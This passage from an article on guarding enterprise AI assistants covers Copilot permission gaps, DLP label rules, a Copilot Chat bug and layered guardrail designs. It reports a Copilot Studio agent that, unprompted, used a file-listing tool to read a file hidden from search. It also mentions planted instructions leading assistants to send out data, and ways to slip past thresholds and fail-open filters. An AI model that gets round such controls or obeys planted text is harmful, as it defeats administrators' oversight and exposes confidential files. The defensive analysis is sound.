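Ben could have opened the plan without Copilot, but he probably wouldn't have found it. If he can open 100,000 files, checking each for 30 seconds would take more than 800 hours. The company's old keyword search would have been much faster, but only if Ben had guessed the right words, and the plan may refer to the layoffs only as "Project Maple". Copilot can find a passage by its meaning. It can also bring up a file the user wasn't looking for, as it did in the sketch.

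Bargury argues that companies built their permission systems for humans and relied on effort to deter curious people, which doesn't work on agents because they don't get tired. The problem is older than language models. Delve, an earlier Microsoft tool that suggested colleagues' documents, exposed careless permissions in the same way, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025).

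The remedy is to correct the permissions. Microsoft provides reports that help administrators find the riskiest sites and recommends a policy that detects links "anyone" can open. An administrator can also use Restricted Access Control to limit a whole site, such as HR's, to chosen groups. Microsoft (2026) extended this limit to its company-wide search in late July. If HR restricts its site to the HR group, Ben can no longer open the Staffing folder, even though it was carelessly shared.

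Software can list who has access to files, but someone who knows the files has to decide who should have it. Reviewing 3,000 sites at 15 minutes each would take 750 hours, which is why many companies want some protection until the review is done.

### Files without a label

A sensitivity label can provide some of that protection, because a rule can act on it even when the list of readers is wrong. In Purview, an administrator can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps Copilot from processing any file or email labelled "Confidential". As Microsoft 365 for IT Pros explains, the files stay in the search index, but Copilot ignores them when looking for material for an answer.

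Such a rule decides what Copilot may process. Bertram points out that it doesn't change who has permission to read a file. If HR labels the overshared plan, Ben can still open it by hand, but Ana, who is meant to read it, can no longer ask Copilot to summarise it. A company might prefer to apply the rule to engineering but not to HR. According to the blog Information security and compliance, in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), Microsoft's feature for limiting a Copilot rule to one department was still in preview at the start of December.

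The rule also doesn't hide the file's existence. Microsoft says excluded items can still appear among an answer's citations. Brenda would learn a good deal from a title like "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" even if Copilot never read the file.

If nobody has labelled the plan, the rule won't apply to it. A file can also be labelled "Highly Confidential" when no Copilot rule covers that label. Bertram advises administrators to check for this before promising the legal department that Copilot can't read a library. Some companies can't use the rule because Microsoft includes it only in its more expensive licences and add-ons.

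Labelling old files takes time even when software does it. Microsoft is raising the limit for automatic labelling to 500,000 files a day for each customer, according to *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Information security and compliance, 2026). At that rate, a company with 20 million files would need at least 40 days. The software can also mislabel files.

When a confidential document has no sensitivity label, new documents made from it can lack one too. Since July 2026, Copilot has given each file it creates the highest sensitivity label found in the file's sources, according to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026). When Kusenberg asked Copilot to turn a conversation about an invented acquisition into a report, Copilot automatically labelled the report "Highly Confidential". But if Ana asks Copilot for a two-page version of an unlabelled layoffs plan, the new file has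 no label to inherit.

Microsoft plans to reduce this dependence on labels. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a control for Cowork, Microsoft's assistant for longer tasks. The control would keep files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Purview had already classified their content as sensitive, even if they had no label. Microsoft estimates a January 2027 date for both the preview and the general release, though Information security and compliance advises customers to treat roadmap dates as planning signals.

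How well the control works will depend on what Purview can detect. Its existing "sensitive information types" include card numbers, passport numbers and types that the customer defines. If the new control uses these types, it should work well for a spreadsheet of card numbers, but it would probably miss the layoffs plan unless HR had defined a type for HR reference numbers and the plan contained one.

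### Confidential emails in Copilot Chat

In early 2026, Copilot summarised correctly labelled emails that a DLP rule should have excluded. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives the fullest account. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in service advisory CW1226324, issued on 3 February. The error let Copilot Chat pick up messages with confidential labels in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders, including the inbox, don't appear to have been affected.

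By 10 February Microsoft was distributing a fix, and it expected to finish by the 24th. Most people heard about the error only after the news site Bleeping Computer reported it on 18 February, according to CPO Magazine.

A test by Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, run after the fix arrived, shows what the rule should have done. The site's author sent a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. During the fault, it could have summarised the message.

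Briefly's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot* quotes Microsoft's reply to the BBC. Microsoft said the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see", but admitted that Copilot's behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience", which is supposed to exclude protected content.

Microsoft and the customers who complained can both be right, because they were concerned with different decisions. Ana wrote the messages in her Sent Items and Drafts, and the error did not change her access to them. Nothing in the accounts suggests that Copilot showed them to Ben. But the customers had separately decided that Copilot must not process emails with a certain label, and Copilot processed them anyway.

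A company can have good reasons for that second decision even when the user knows what the email says. Suppose Ana emails the chief executive about the layoffs and labels the message "Confidential". The next day she asks Copilot to draft an update for the engineering managers, and it includes a sentence based on her email. If she sends the draft without noticing, the managers learn about the layoffs, even though Copilot used only a message she was allowed to read. Other companies may have promised a client that they won't process its documents with AI. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of a company that wants to keep personal data out of Copilot's summaries because of European privacy law.

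Microsoft was less convincing when it said in its reply that "our access controls and data protection policies remained intact". This seems to be true of the access controls, but Copilot failed to apply the policies in two folders, so they were intact only in the sense that nobody had changed the settings.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros says the drafts matter less because the user hasn't shared them with anyone, but "a policy is a policy". It also asks how Microsoft tests its software, since every confidential message a user sends normally ends up in Sent Items. It is unclear whether the error had always existed or came with an update.

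Errors in a rule's code tend to follow a pattern, whereas a classifier's misses are often scattered. A classifier with a 5% miss rate might miss the occasional labelled email. The Copilot fault could expose any labelled message in the two folders, including the most sensitive, but a single test message in each folder would have had a good chance of revealing it. To catch such faults, a company can keep a few labelled dummy emails and files in different places and ask Copilot about them after every update.

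Bertram recommends asking the same question before and after turning on a rule. Otherwise an administrator might credit the rule when Copilot had just failed to find the file. The second test shouldn't come too soon, because Microsoft says a changed policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. In *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, Redmond (2026) found that some new policies took much longer.

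### Other routes to the same file

A rule can work correctly and still cover only some of the ways text reaches the assistant. A Purview rule can stop Copilot from answering when a user types a customer's card number into a prompt, but it checks only typed text, so it doesn't scan an uploaded spreadsheet with a thousand card numbers. *Information security and compliance* reports that this gap was still open at the start of December 2026 and that Microsoft has announced a preview to close it.

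Until the spring of 2026, the rule for labelled files had a similar gap. It covered files in SharePoint and OneDrive, but if Ana had saved a copy of the plan on her laptop and opened it in Word, Copilot could have summarised it even though the label was still in the file. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) explains that the service behind Copilot looked up the label using the file's SharePoint or OneDrive address, which a file on a laptop doesn't have. Microsoft changed the Office apps to read the label and pass it on themselves. In June, it expected the change to reach all customers by the end of that month.

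The gap is harder to close when a control hides files without restricting access to them. Restricted Content Discovery lets an administrator keep a SharePoint site out of company-wide search and Copilot. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes it as a way to protect risky sites while the company corrects their permissions. Anyone who already had access can still open the files. The setting can take more than a week to reach the search index for a site with over 500,000 items. Microsoft also warns that hiding too many sites makes Copilot's answers worse.

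At first, a hidden file could still appear in search or Copilot for users who had recently worked with it. Microsoft (2026) removed this exception in late July. More companies will probably depend on the feature because Microsoft is retiring an older one, Restricted SharePoint Search, by 31 January 2027.

*Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn’t Stop Your Agents* (Heil, 2026) describes a test by Julian Kusenberg and Tomislav Karafilov. They hid a site containing two Word documents and searched for a distinctive keyword, using an account with full access to the files. Company-wide search, Copilot Chat and Copilot Search all found nothing. A search from within the site found the file, as Microsoft says it will.

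They then asked an agent made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, what it could find about the keyword. The agent searched for the word itself, then for related meanings, and also tried several variations, but got no results. Without being told to, it then switched to a tool that lists a site's files by details such as when they were last changed. The list included the hidden file, which the agent read and summarized with citations.

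The agent didn't bypass any permissions, because the user could have opened the file directly. The test was small, with one company account and two documents. The agent's builders had also already given it the site as a source, and an assistant that had to find the site itself might have failed.

The result still matters for a company that hides an overshared HR site until it can correct the permissions. If Ben's account can open the plan, an agent working for Ben might reach it too. Kusenberg and Karafilov didn't test an ordinary employee with overly broad access, and Heil advises companies to test this themselves. Instructions planted in documents or links have also led assistants to send out data that their user could read, and permission checks don't address this. Copilot was one such assistant before Microsoft fixed the flaw described in OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft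 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026).

Microsoft's controls differ in which routes they close. This comparison draws on Microsoft's documentation, Bertram's guide and the agent test:

| Control | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DLP rule for a label | Copilot's use of labelled files and emails | Titles in citations, calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025, opening the file directly |
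| Label setting that stops content analysis | Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook | Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Company-wide search and Copilot's own search | Search within the site, at least one kind of agent, opening the file directly |
| Restricted Access Control | Access by anyone outside the chosen groups | Use of Copilot by members of those groups |
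| Encryption without the right to extract text | Copilot's use of the content, wherever the file goes | Reading by people with permission |

Encryption covers the most routes because it doesn't depend on each part of Copilot checking a rule. Copilot needs the right to extract text from an encrypted file, and a label can withhold that right while still letting people view the file. Those people then can't copy from it either. For the layoffs plan, HR could restrict the site to its own group and encrypt the file. Ben then couldn't open the plan, and Ana could read it but would have to write any summary herself.

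## Combining rules and models in one system

An assistant that serves both Ana and Ben needs several checks, because each kind of check has weaknesses that another may cover. Suppose the company runs a rule and a classifier on every request, and either can block it. A harmful request gets through only if both miss it, and an acceptable one gets through only if both allow it. If their errors are independent, so that an error by one tells you nothing about the other, the combined rates are:

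miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)

In the earlier example of 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the narrow rule missed 60% of harmful requests and blocked 0.05% of acceptable ones. The classifier missed 5% of harmful requests and blocked 1% of acceptable ones. Together they would miss 3% of harmful requests (0.6 × 0.05) and block about 1.05% of acceptable ones.

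In practice, rules and classifiers often make the same errors. A threat in unusual slang, for example, may contain no listed word and also get a low score from the classifier. If the rule misses everything that the classifier misses, the joint miss rate stays at the classifier's 5%.

| | Harmful, let through | Acceptable, blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier alone | 50 | 9,990 |
| Plus a rule with independent errors | 30 | about 10,480 |
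| Plus a rule that misses everything the classifier misses | 50 | about 10,480 |
| Plus a rule that catches everything the classifier misses | 0 | about 10,480 |

The benefit of a second check comes from the harmful requests it catches that the first one misses. The rule catches 400 harmful requests in all three combinations, so you can't tell from its recall alone which row applies. Even if the two checks' errors are independent, adding the rule blocks about 25 more acceptable requests for each additional harmful one it stops.

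Adding checks doesn't remove a weakness that they all share. If 2% of harmful requests are in a language that none of the checks can handle, at least 2% will get through. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered guardrails, warns that layers with the same training data, base models or policy categories tend to fail together.

### Measuring the overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which a guardrail should block. The rules are a later version of AgentTrust's.

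| Pair | Misses alone | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The two judges often missed the same actions, and using a judge from another vendor helped little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on general test questions. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often.

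Rules can therefore be a better addition to a judge than another judge. Yang found that adding the rules to a group of three judges caught 17 to 28 more dangerous actions, depending on the group, while adding a fourth judge caught 0 to 13 more. But improving the rules didn't always improve the combination. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

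These results probably overstate how well the rules work, because their developers had tuned or patched them using most of the actions. The rest were new actions from Yang's second report, and the rules missed more than half of the dangerous ones. Adding a check that misses half of dangerous actions can do little more than halve the number another check misses, even if their errors are independent. Yang found no clear link between the rules' errors and the judges', but couldn't establish that they were independent, and no attacker adapted to the checks.

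The measured miss rate also depends on how a company counts requests for human review. One judge, GPT-5.5, sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those 47 count as stopped and 9.8% if they don't. The higher figure applies to a company where nobody reads the review queue.

Testing each check separately can also give the wrong false positive rate for the combined system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks. When they ran separately, 60% of a set of harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. The assembled system refused 83%, possibly because some safeguards change the text that others receive. A company should therefore measure the complete system as well as its parts.

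### Which verdict wins

The company also has to decide which checks run first and what happens when they disagree.

| Arrangement | What happens | Where it works well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final block | A rule stops the request, and no later check can reverse this | Secret keys, verified card numbers, denied permissions |
| Final allow | A rule passes the request without consulting a model | Fixed requests that the application writes itself |
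| Escalation | A model sees only what cheaper checks leave undecided | Possibly harmful messages |
| Override | A model gives its verdict, but a rule can reverse an approval | Clear violations where the company wants a record of the model's opinion |

Letting a rule give final approval is risky for text that users write. If a rule approves every message containing "kill a process", a user can get a threat approved by putting those words in front of it. The rule should match the whole message, such as the text the application sends when someone clicks "Show my holiday balance".

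Escalation saves time and money but leaves some errors uncorrected. indepth.dev's *Building Model Armor*, a tutorial for developers, describes a system that allows messages scoring below 0.50 on a classifier, blocks those at 0.85 or above and sends the rest to an LLM judge. With the invented scores from the section on classifiers, the judge would receive the quoted complaint (0.71) and the request for a frightening note (0.66). It could allow the complaint and block the note, which no single threshold could do. But it would not receive the threat "Remind her that I know where her children go to school", which scored only 0.41. Lowering the bottom threshold to 0.40 would send the threat to the judge, along with the harmless request to kill the background music.

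In an example from Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a language model classifies a friendly product review as safe, but the review contains an email address, which the policy forbids. A rule then changes the verdict to "block" and keeps the model's reasoning in the record. Running the rule first would give the same verdict and avoid a model call, but reviewers couldn't then look for cases where the model's verdict differed from the rule's for a good reason.

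When two filters disagree, a simple policy is to apply the stricter verdict. Google's filtering service, Model Armor, does this in one configuration. An administrator can set a minimum level of protection for a whole project, called floor settings. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, if the platform's own safety filters are also on, both run and the more restrictive outcome applies. But if a developer attaches a different template to a request, it overrides the floor settings, so a lenient template can weaken protection that the administrator thought was the minimum.

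For harmful content, the model should usually decide, and rules should block only a short list of patterns that almost never appear in acceptable messages. A rule can send Ben's message to the judge because it contains the word "kill", but shouldn't block it for that word alone.

For documents, a denied permission should be final. A model that approves Ben's request for the layoffs plan has no better information about what HR decided than the permission record. Letting the model overrule the record would also add the model's errors to the system. Suppose the records are correct and block every forbidden question. If a model can overrule them and wrongly approves 9% of forbidden questions, as ARBITER did, the system's miss rate rises from zero to 9%.

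If the record itself is wrong, somebody in HR should correct it. The assistant could help by drafting an access request for a new HR officer. Even if Ana is allowed to read a file, the content checks should still be able to block a request from her, such as one to turn the file into a threat.

### BACGuard

*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes BACGuard, a program that sits in front of a web application and enforces permissions that the application's own code fails to check. It verifies the user's login, looks up the owner of the requested record in the application's database and decides by rule whether the user may have it. Requests that the rules can't resolve go to a language model, which also inspects some answers for other people's data.

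Ndebugre compared this hybrid with two designs that use models for most decisions, one with a single model agent and the other with several that divide the work. The costs and times below are for a run of 55 requests, and the error rates come from a related test on the same application.

| | Model calls per run | Cost per run | Median decision time | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
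| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid | 3.9 | $0.003 | about 1 ms | 100% | 0% |
| One agent | 32.7 | $0.029 | 1.39 s | 83% | 7.9% |
| Several agents | 65 | $0.067 | 2.9 s | 100% | 0.7% |

The hybrid was far cheaper, but the 100% block rate comes from only five attacks, each repeated 30 times. The repeats test whether a model answers consistently, but not whether it would stop different attacks. The evidence on false positives is somewhat better, since the hybrid blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests in a larger test with simulated users.

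Some users also waited longer than the median time, because requests that went to the model took about two seconds. When Ndebugre sent 300 requests at once, with 10% going to the model, the system handled 42 requests per second, compared with 232 without BACGuard.

Ordinary rules stopped four of the five attacks, and the model caught the fifth by finding another user's data in an answer. In Ndebugre's comparison of designs, no incoming request needed a model's decision. The experiment is therefore good evidence for looking up ownership in a database, but it barely tests how well a model resolves unclear permissions.

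A rule based only on ownership records can also be too simple. In constructed tests with shared files, a rule that allowed access only to owners blocked three of five legitimate requests. A version that also checked the sharing records blocked none. When the records conflict, that version leaves the decision to the application or a reviewer.

### Uber's Persona Guardrail

Uber had a different problem, which was keeping each customer-facing assistant to its own job. A ride-booking assistant should refuse to give medical advice, for example, even if the question is harmless. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, compared four ways to decide whether a request belongs:

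| Method | Accuracy | Works for new assistants | Upkeep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the request with lists of examples | Low | Low | High |
| Fine-tune a classifier | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Use example lists, then an LLM for unclear cases | High | High | High |
| Give an LLM a written description of the job | High | High | Low |

Uber chose the LLM with a written description. It rated the hybrid equally accurate but would have had to maintain a database of examples for every assistant as well as the system that runs the model. The example lists in this comparison match by similarity of meaning, so they aren't rules in the strict sense. The ratings are also only "low", "medium" and "high", which could hide small differences in accuracy.

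Uber also wanted nine in ten checks to take less than 100 milliseconds. Models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs couldn't meet this limit consistently because of network delays, so Uber runs an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on its own machines. The model outputs only one word, "allow" or "block", and reuses stored computation for the instructions that every request shares. A smaller model was slightly faster but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests.

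The researchers also tested what to put in the written description, using 2,000 messages, about half of which the guardrail should block. A list of permitted tasks gave 95.9% accuracy after one round of revision, and a list of forbidden ones gave 71.2%. Adding the forbidden list to the permitted one reduced misses from 47 to 20 but raised false positives from 36 to 82.

That is 46 more false positives and 27 fewer misses. If only 1% of real requests deserved blocking, the same change in error rates would block about 170 more legitimate requests for each additional bad one it stopped. Uber was therefore probably right to prefer the list of permitted tasks alone.

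Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of requests and wrongly allows fewer than 2%. Uber also rejects texts that are too long for the guardrail, which make up 2.1% of its traffic. If most of those are legitimate, the length limit wrongly rejects more texts than the language model does.

### When a check fails or finishes late

When a guardrail crashes or takes too long, the system either lets the request through unchecked (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed). Failing open keeps the assistant available, and cloud providers sometimes choose it for their customers.

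Google Cloud says its platform skips Model Armor and continues if the service is unreachable or has an internal error. Microsoft says requests in Azure also continue if the content filter is down or too slow. The application receives the normal success status (200), with an error message in the response indicating that the filter didn't run. A developer who wants to fail closed has to check for this message and withhold the answer when it appears.

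Random failures do little harm to a content filter, even if it fails open, meaning it lets requests through unchecked. If the classifier is unavailable 0.1% of the time, about 43 minutes a month, failing open raises the miss rate from 5% to about 5.1%. But an attacker who can cause failures, perhaps by sending extremely long messages, could get every harmful request through. During a failure, a company could allow requests for rude jokes but block requests about weapons.

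Permission checks should always fail closed. If the server can't reach the permission records, the assistant shouldn't search any restricted documents, but it can still answer Ben's Python question from the model's general knowledge.

Streaming creates a similar choice between speed and safety. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. By default, Bedrock holds back each piece of an answer until the guardrail has checked it. In asynchronous mode it sends the text immediately and checks it in the background, so users may see forbidden content before the stream stops. Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information.

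Azure offers the same choice. Microsoft's *Content streaming* says the asynchronous filter reports a violation within about 1,000 characters, and recommends that applications remove text they have already displayed. But 1,000 characters is roughly 170 words, enough to name every team in the layoffs plan. Microsoft suggests this mode for internal development tools, among other uses. It would be a poor choice for an internal assistant that relied on an output filter to protect confidential files. If the system checks Ben's permissions before the search, the plan never reaches the model, so the streaming mode doesn't affect his access.

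### Logs and new versions

When a user complains about a blocked request, the company has to be able to find out what caused the block. Besides the input, score, policy and model version that auditors need, it should save the user's ID, the rules that matched, the threshold and whether any check failed to run. For documents, it should also save which files the search returned and the permission decision for each.

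The log needs to record the model version that answered, which may not be the one the company requested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the response field that names the model.

Logs can also leak documents. If they include Ana's questions and the assistant's answers, anyone who can read them can learn about the layoffs. Uber leaves prompts and answers out of its routine measurements and keeps only samples for investigating errors, with restricted access and a deletion date.

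A new model version can change both error rates considerably. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions and flagged 76 of 379 harmless ones. Sonnet 5 missed 95 and flagged 4. A company that switched without testing might take the sharp drop in user complaints as an improvement, even though more than four times as many dangerous actions got through.

Uber's procedure for changing a policy would also work for a new rule or model:

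1. Run the new version on three sets of saved examples: clear cases, attacks, and samples of real traffic. None of them should be examples that prompted the change.
2. Have a person approve it.
3. Run it in "shadow mode", where it judges real requests but doesn't affect users.
4. Turn it on for a small part of the traffic, and restore the old version if results get worse.

In shadow mode, a disagreement between the two versions doesn't show which is right. Uber has a stronger model classify samples of real traffic without access to the guardrail's decisions. People then review the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and some where they agree.

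Permission rules need a different test because the right answers are already known. The company can reuse the dummy files that could have exposed the Copilot Chat fault, add test accounts for HR, engineering and other groups, and list which files each account should be able to retrieve. If any account retrieves a file it shouldn't, the company should stop the release.

### Three requests through one design

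In the company's finished assistant, the server could take Ben's identity from his login and apply a few narrow text rules, such as patterns for secret keys. A classifier would then score the message. The system would allow messages scoring below 0.40, block those scoring 0.85 or above, and send the rest to an LLM judge, which would decide using a written policy.

Meanwhile, the server searches the documents using Ben's permissions and checks the results against the live records. If the content checks block the message, the server discards the results. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and the server checks each part before Ben sees it.

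| Step | "How do I kill a process in Python?" | "Write him a note that makes him too scared to come to work" | "Which teams lose people in the spring?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text rules | No match | No match | No match |
| Classifier (invented scores) | 0.06, allows | 0.66, undecided | 0.03, allows |
| LLM judge | Not needed | Blocks it as a threat | Not needed |
| Document search | Returns engineering guides | Server discards the results | Leaves out the layoffs plan |
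| What Ben sees | Instructions | A refusal and a way to appeal | "I couldn't find anything about that" |

At the speeds measured earlier, the classifier would delay the Python question by about 0.2 seconds, and the classifier and judge together would delay the request for the note by about 0.9 seconds. If the classifier doesn't respond within a second, the server sends the message straight to the judge. If the judge fails too, the server sends Ben a message to try again later.

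When Ana asks about the spring, her message gets the same classifier score as Ben's. The search includes HR's files, so she gets an answer from the plan. One output rule also checks the user's account and blocks HR reference numbers such as HR-2026-014 unless the user belongs to the HR group.

Ben can't get the plan by claiming to be Ana or rewording his question, because the search uses his login. He has a better chance of getting the threatening note, since a reworded request might get past both the classifier and the judge. The server should therefore count blocked requests and alert a person after several similar ones.

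Ben can still get the plan under this design if somebody has shared the Staffing folder with the whole company. The output rule would then block only answers that quote the HR reference number.
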